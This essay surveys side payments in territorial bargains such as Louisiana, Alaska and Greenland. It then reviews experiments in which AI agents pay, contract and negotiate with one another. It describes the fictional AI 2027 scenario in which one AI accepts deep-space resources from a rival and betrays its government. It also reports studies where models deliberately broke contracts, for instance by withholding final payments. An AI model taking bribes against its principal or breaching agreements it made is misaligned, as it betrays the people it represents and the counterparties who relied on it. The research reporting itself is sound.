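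Each seller took a different risk over payment. Napoleon wanted money at once, so France sold its bonds at a discount through two banks, Barings of London and Hope of Amsterdam. Russia handed over Alaska in October 1867 but waited until August 1868 for its gold, because the House of Representatives delayed approving the money. Denmark accepted, as part of its price, an assurance that the United States would not object if Denmark extended its control to all of Greenland.

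An assurance like that can be valuable. In 1933 an international court upheld Denmark's claim to eastern Greenland against Norway, partly because a Norwegian foreign minister had given a similar assurance. But both countries had accepted the court's authority, and a state can break such an assurance where no court has jurisdiction.

Sellers did not always choose freely, and the people living on the land usually had no say. According to Fearon, threats in the US Senate seem to have made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana. Before the sale of the Danish islands, the American secretary of state warned that the United States might occupy them if it thought Germany was about to gain control. Danish voters approved that sale in a referendum, but the islanders had no official vote. In Louisiana and Alaska, the United States bought another empire's claim to land where Native peoples lived, and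 the price included nothing for them.

### The attempt to acquire Greenland

A century after accepting Denmark's claims in Greenland, the United States tried to acquire the island. President Trump first expressed interest in buying it in 2019. According to NDTV's *A Timeline Of Trump's Interest In Greenland Since 2019*, he called American ownership an absolute necessity in December 2024, shortly before returning to office. Greenland's prime minister replied that the island was not for sale and never would be. All five parties in Greenland's parliament rejected the idea in March 2025. Trump refused to rule out military force, and in January 2026 he announced a 10 percent import tax on goods from eight European countries that opposed him.

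American officials also discussed paying each Greenlander between $10,000 and $100,000 to leave Denmark and perhaps join the United States, according to unnamed sources in RTÉ's *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*. Paying all 57,000 residents would have cost between $570 million and $5.7 billion. Denmark already gives Greenland about $600 million a year, or more than $10,000 per resident, so the largest payment would have equaled less than ten years of this support.

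A larger sum might not have worked either. Polls showed strong resistance to joining the United States, according to TRT World's *US weighs cash offer to lure Greenland away from Denmark* (2026), although most Greenlanders favour independence in principle. It was also unclear who could sell the island. Since 2009 Danish law has let Greenlanders choose independence, so Denmark could not hand over Greenland on its own, as it had the West Indies. Payments to residents would have gone to the people who could vote on the change, but the result would also have bound those who refused the money.

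Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed an agreement on 22 September 2026 that reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). The United States may expand its existing space base, set up defence areas at two named sites and add others later. No state outside NATO may build military installations on the island. The agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would remain in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations. The Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to none, according to Gândul's *Parlamentul Danemarcei a ratificat un acord de securitate*.

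The three governments divided something that had seemed indivisible by separating military access to Greenland from ownership of it. Both sides' descriptions of the agreement can therefore be roughly right. Trump claimed "permanent control" over the island's security, while Denmark and Greenland said they had given up no sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026).

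The terms ABC News lists include no payment to Denmark or Greenland, which largely got relief from pressure in return. Trump had already withdrawn the tariff threat in January, when he announced the outline of a deal. Relief from a threat is a poor model for side payments, because a state that wins concessions by making threats has a reason to make more.

### Refusals at any price

A party that says its land is not for sale may be bargaining for a higher price, or it may be unwilling to sell at any price. If it is unwilling, the quasilinear formula does not describe its preferences.

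Powell summarises several scholars' arguments about how land comes to seem indivisible. Ron Hassner finds that people often see sacred places this way, and that other disputed land comes to seem indivisible the longer a dispute lasts. Stacie Goddard argues that whether land seems indivisible depends largely on how leaders justify their claims while bargaining. A leader who has told the public that the land belongs to the nation by right will find it hard to accept half.

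Monica Toft gives a reason for refusing to give up land that does not depend on the land being sacred. A state with many regions that might want to leave may refuse independence to one because the others would then ask for it too. Any payment it accepted for that region would have to make up for all the later claims. Her cases include Russia's refusal to let Chechnya go.

Money can make such refusals firmer. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, adding money or other material benefits to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced both. These were survey answers, not government decisions, but they suggest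 that opening with a cash offer can do harm.

Powell's lottery would do little to satisfy people who find even a chance of losing a holy site unacceptable. He takes the value of the prize as given and shows only that the states would prefer the lottery to a war with the same odds. A government might lose office for agreeing to the lottery, and could survive losing a war it had been seen to fight.

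An agent negotiating for a state can use a minimum price for most things, but it needs a rule against trading the others at all. If it had a price for them, however high, it would sell to someone who offered more. It should also get its principal's approval before it offers money for something the other side may hold sacred.

### Whether value grows with the amount

Land far from a country's centre can work roughly like money. Russia feared that Britain would seize Alaska in a war, so it could treat the territory as an asset to sell. Giving up homeland, however, causes political damage even when the area is small. If a government needed 50 units of compensation for that damage and 1 more for each 100 square kilometres, the first 100 square kilometres would cost the buyer 51 and the next 100 only 1. Ceding a small area of homeland is therefore a very inefficient way to pay, and a lease or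 right of access may give the buyer most of what it wants without that damage.

The value of minerals to a state is closer to proportional to their quantity, because states can resell them. Greenland has 1.5 million tonnes of rare earth reserves, the eighth-largest in the world, according to DW, citing the US Geological Survey. Mines worldwide produced roughly 390,000 tonnes in 2024, so the reserves equal about four years of output. Arms makers and electronics firms need these metals, and China dominates the refining. A state that feared losing its supply would pay far more than the market price for the tonnes its defence industry couldn't do without, and about the market price for the rest. Similarly, the robotics firm valued compute credits less beyond its planned spending. Unlike expiring credits, surplus metal keeps its resale value, although selling a very large amount would lower the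 price.

Ore still in the ground is worth much less than metal. A mine can take more than a decade to open, and the host country can change its laws in the meantime. In 2021 Greenland's parliament restricted uranium mining, which blocked work on one of the island's largest rare earth deposits because the ore there also contains uranium. A state that accepts mining rights as payment should value them by how much it expects to extract under future governments.

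Resources in space are larger still but harder to hand over. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or other bodies as territory. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own what they extract there, though some governments dispute that this is compatible with the treaty. A state could pay with material it had already mined, or promise to leave an asteroid to someone else. The value of a very large share depends on what the recipient wants. A state that cares mainly about its citizens' comfort might gain little from a second asteroid once the first had met their needs, while an AI system built to produce as much of something as possible might value each additional asteroid as much as the first. Both could gain if the state kept resources near Earth and the AI system took more of the distant ones.

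Distant resources also have an advantage over the hill, because they can't change the balance of power until someone reaches them. That could take decades or far longer, and until then the recipient has only a promise.

### Bargains between rival AIs in *AI 2027*

The best-known published example of such a bargain is fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese systems jointly design a new AI to enforce a compromise between their goals. In the other, the American system offers the Chinese system a share of the resources of deep space in return for its cooperation. The two systems agree on how a conflict would probably turn out, and the Chinese system accepts and betrays its government.

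Nobody has observed AI systems striking bargains of this kind, and the story is not evidence that they would, but it helps show what such a bargain would need. The two systems reach the same estimate of the odds, which removes the first obstacle Fearon identified. In the ending with the jointly designed AI, the new system enforces the deal because there is no court to do so. In the deep-space ending, the Chinese system has to rely on its rival to hand over the resources long after the rival has won, which is the promise that Fearon's and Powell's models give the most reason to doubt.

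Another problem with the deep-space deal is that the resources go to the Chinese system itself, while the state it was supposed to represent loses. If the negotiator were human, this would be a bribe, which governments try to prevent by watching their negotiators' bank accounts. A government that sent an AI agent to negotiate would need to know what the agent itself values, then check that the other side had not offered it any of those things.

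## Experiments in which AI agents pay one another

The deep-space bargain in *AI 2027* is fiction, but researchers have let AI agents pay one another in experiments since at least 2020. Most of these payments were in points, and a few in dollars.

### Reward as payment

The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more of a numerical reward. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues also let each program give reward to the others. In one of their games, a door opens only while someone pulls a lever. Going through the door earns 10 points and pulling the lever loses 1, so two players can earn 9 between them, but neither gains by being the one who pulls the lever. Ordinary learning programs failed to solve the game. Programs that learned to give reward came close to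 9, because the one that used the door rewarded the one that pulled the lever. Each program decided how much to give by estimating how the gift would change what the recipient learned.

Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced gifts with contracts in *Get It in Writing* (2023). One agent proposes a rule for moving reward between the agents in certain situations, and the rule binds everyone if all accept it. They proved that if the agents can see the whole game and choose from a wide enough range of contracts, rational agents will reach the outcome with the largest total reward. Jackson and Wilkie's firms could fall short of this because each made its promises separately. The agents in the experiments had less freedom than those in the proof, because the researchers fixed the contract's form and let them bargain only over a number in it.

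In both designs, agents pay one another in reward. A program's score is what it earns in the game, plus what it receives, minus what it gives away, which is the quasilinear formula with points in place of money. The thousandth point is worth as much as the first, and the computer transfers points instantly and without loss. The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to use an ideal medium of exchange, but because the rules guarantee these properties, they cannot test how agents would handle a real one.

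### Barter, IOUs and money

Agents built on language models can negotiate in words and have more patience for haggling than people do. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas asked whether such agents would need money. They gave each agent one good and made it want a different one. Each agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

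| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter | Worked in very small groups, but success fell below 50 percent by 8 to 12 agents |
| Central planner | Slightly better than barter |
| Barter with IOUs | Some extra trades, but no lasting improvement as the group grew |
| Money and an exchange | Every agent got what it wanted |

Barter probably failed because few pairs of agents wanted each other's goods. If eight agents each want one of the others' goods, assigned at random so that no two want the same one, only about one agent in eight can get what it wants by a direct swap. The others need a chain of trades in which some agent accepts a good it doesn't want in order to trade it on. IOUs could have solved this if the agents had passed them on as money, but they never did, although the models described this as sensible in conversation.

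The last row of the table overstates what money achieved, because Krishnan and Imas introduced money and an exchange together. The exchange collected bids and offers in one place, so no agent had to search for a partner. In a run with eight agents, it received 23 messages and sent 23, and prices never moved. Software that finds chains of swaps, like the software used for kidney donors whose relatives need a different blood type, might have done nearly as well without money.

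The failure of barter matters more for side payments, because a party that has to compensate another for giving something up will seldom own what the other wants. In this experiment, the problem became serious with only eight agents.

### Points that enforce a promise

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. In one of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the games were played once with no way to commit, the models chose the selfish action throughout.

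A side payment can change this. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1.5 points instead of 3, less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 for defecting. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point has the same effect.

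Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts of this kind with three other remedies: repeated play, a record of each player's past behaviour, and a mediator that players could authorise to act for them. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed, so repeated play may work poorly for agents that deal mostly with strangers.

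*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents could not pay one another. Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives who had to agree unanimously on a plan. In one game, the three would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The representative who controlled the ballot proposed a plan worth 77, 33 and 71 points. The second representative would have lost 9 points and voted no, so the vote failed. Across 120 votes, the representatives accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 would have left one representative with fewer points, and that representative vetoed it.

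That rejected plan had the largest total of any on the menu, 181 points. If the proposer could have paid the second representative 25 points, the three would have received 52, 58 and 71. The second representative had asked for a compromise worth 51, 58 and 60, so the payment would have left nobody worse off than under that compromise. Ali didn't test whether the agents would have found such a payment.

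### Contracts that agents write themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse and colleagues tested whether agents could write useful contracts. Their game, CT-Bench, is played on a small board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one player has mostly red chips while the other has mostly blue. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each unused chip. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards, in most cases once per board.

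At first the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced the promises. The models failed to honour 32 percent of them on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these failures may have been accidental, since a player can run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players sign a contract before the first move. In the most successful version, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, a judge model turned the agreement into a short piece of structured data, and the game collected the chips automatically. A player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. This version raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal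 in 79 percent of games, up from 61 percent.

A vague agreement can be worse than none, even when someone enforces it. When the players kept the contract in ordinary language and the judge interpreted it on each turn, both finished on only 46 percent of those boards, fewer than with no contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few. But players with a contract in ordinary language more often treated it as complete and refused the extra trades they still needed.

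A third kind of contract is closest to a side payment. Each player could promise the other up to 20 points from its own final score if it reached the goal. The limit ensured that a player who owed points would always have enough to pay.

On 40 of the boards, the stronger player could finish alone and the weaker could not. Suppose the weaker player needs one chip. If the stronger player supplies it, the stronger loses 5 points and the weaker finishes in six moves with 75 points instead of none. Any payment above 5 points, up to the limit of 20, would leave both better off. Without contracts, no model reached a result on these boards that beat what both players could get alone. The contracts over squares raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but gave the stronger player no significant gain, so the stronger player was helping for almost nothing when the weaker could easily have paid.

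Contracts over points often had lopsided terms. On 39 percent of these boards, only one player was due to receive anything. Stronger players who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer secured a net 7.4 points on average. The same models tended to split evenly when the contract was about squares. Points are easier to compare than squares, whose value depends on the route a player plans to take.

### Withholding the last payment

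*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) let agents break their promises, which the automatic contracts in CT-Bench had prevented. It also used much newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract, then alternate between weeks when the customer pays and weeks when the caterer delivers. Ingredient prices change, food spoils and some supplies go missing.

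The models reached an agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal. Nearly all of these contracts came from the two most unpredictable settings. The models rarely added clauses for what should happen if a delivery fell short unless the researchers prompted them to, and the clauses helped little.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models would keep their contracts by pairing them with a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. It ended with 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash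 in 16 percent. In one game, a Claude supplier delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped.

In the container-cleaning example, the risk to firm A was that firm B would withhold the last payment. Contracts that were easy to fulfil were no safer. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

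The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own score. When the researchers forbade them to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the agents broke between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of contracts, and much of their extra profit also disappeared. A principal who wants its agent to keep promises should therefore say so in its instructions, but the other side usually can't see those instructions, so it has good reason to ask for escrow.

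The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner cheated from the start, they usually quickly stopped cooperating, although Claude Opus 5 as a supplier lost about 20 points on average before stopping.

### Real goods and real dollars

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the largest of these trials to end in real payments. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they would sell and buy. Agents then haggled on the company's chat system over more than 500 items without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later brought in and exchanged the goods.

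Anthropic kept the accounts, and the agents never handled money. Afterwards, it paid each person with a gift card, adding their earnings and subtracting their spending. Colleagues in the same building also have good reason to hand over what they have sold. The trial therefore tested bargaining for real stakes, but not payment or trust between strangers.

Anthropic secretly ran the same market four times. Only one run, in which everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, led to real exchanges. In two others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An item would therefore sell for about $5 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with the reverse, a large difference when the average price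 was $20. One buyer would have paid $65 for a broken folding bike sold by Opus and $38 for the same bike sold by Haiku.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice. They could see the price their agent got, but not the price another agent would have got. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

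Good terms also don't help if the agent misjudges what its principal wants. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard that he already owned. In an earlier Anthropic trial, *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Its customers were people, and they were trying to trick it.

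### Who gets the better bargain

A stronger agent does not always win when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds.

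If demand is high, the best contract is for 80 units and earns the two firms a combined average of about $2,160. If demand is low, it is for 40 units and earns them about $960. The payment only divides this gain, so it works like a side payment in the quasilinear model. A buyer who expects high demand gains by pretending to expect low demand, because the seller would then accept a smaller payment.

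The models reached a deal in 98.9 percent of the main negotiations and, before accounting for delay, captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain. They took almost three rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu had told the models that each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, and with that reduction included, the models lost about a third of the gain. In real negotiations between agents, a round may take seconds, so delay may reduce the gain much less.

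Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side hides what a deal is worth to it, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade.

The weakest models made the more basic mistake of accepting contracts that would lose them money, even though the prompts told them to reject such contracts. This happened in 19.2 percent of negotiations between models in the lowest tier, 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. GPT-4o-mini did it in 36 percent of its negotiations. Ordinary code that checks the profit before a deal becomes binding would prevent most of these losses, and any principal who uses a cheap model should have such a check.

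Between models from the same company, the more capable one got more of the gain. GPT-5-mini received 35 percent when it bought from the larger GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 received 52 percent when it bought from GPT-5-mini. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, was among the most capable of the nine, but kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer. A principal can't tell from a model's general ability how well it will bargain, and testing it against the models it is likely to meet would be more useful.

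Instructions also matter, though the evidence on them conflicts. In Liang and Xu's main tests, the patience they assigned to each agent accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gain. A principal can choose its agent's patience freely, and an agent told to act as if it loses little by waiting can hold out for more. Liang and Xu also cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that the entrants' prompts were a central influence on results. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Those instructions came from interviews lasting less than ten minutes, while the competition's entrants designed their prompts to win.

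### What models say they would use

In every experiment so far, the researchers chose what the agents paid with. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026) surveys what 36 models would choose. The institute gave each model 28 open-ended scenarios, nine times each, and classified the 9,072 answers. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3 percent of answers, stablecoins in 33.2 percent, and bank money or government currency in 8.9 percent.

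The breakdown in the institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* is more relevant to side payments. Stablecoins were named for making payments in 53.2 percent of answers, bitcoin in 36.0 percent and ordinary money in 5.1 percent. In 86 answers, some models proposed energy or computing time as a unit for stating prices, but none chose either as a means of payment.

The models only stated these choices, and none held or spent anything. A model that recommended bitcoin paid no fee and lost nothing when the price fell. The prompts also described each model as an independent economic agent, while an agent that bargains for a firm should choose what suits the firm. The answers depended heavily on who had built the model. On average, Anthropic's models chose bitcoin 68 percent of the time and OpenAI's 26 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 chose bitcoin in 91.3 percent of its answers, but it haggled in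 dollars throughout Project Deal because Anthropic had set up the market that way. The payments agents make on public blockchains are almost all in USDC.

The publisher, an institute that works on Bitcoin policy, also has an interest in the result. It says in its release that the findings suggest growing demand for Bitcoin payment systems built for agents. It calls the answers "revealed preferences", a term economists reserve for choices in which the chooser gives something up.

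### Untested conditions

None of the studies described here had agents settle the same deal in different real media, such as dollars, stablecoins and compute credits. The nearest comparisons are in Krishnan and Imas, who tested barter, IOUs and money, and in CT-Bench, which had two currencies, squares and points. CT-Bench and ContractSim tested broken promises, but only by agents that failed or chose not to pay. No agent received a payment that a bank later reversed, a stablecoin that lost its peg or a credit that expired before the agent's principal could use it.

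None of these experiments varied the payment relative to the principal's wealth either. Liang and Xu doubled the retail price in some runs, and Sajja and colleagues gave some suppliers less capital, but a dollar added the same amount to every player's score. The participants in Project Deal each had $100, and a $20 purchase would have made little difference to most of them.

The example of the householder beside the haulage yard would make a simple test. Researchers could tell an agent about the householder's wealth and wish for quiet, have it bargain with the company's agent, and see whether it stopped at about $39,000 or went up to $50,000. They could then give the householder the right to quiet and have the company offer compute credits for that right. The householder's agent should value the credits at almost nothing unless the householder could use or sell them.
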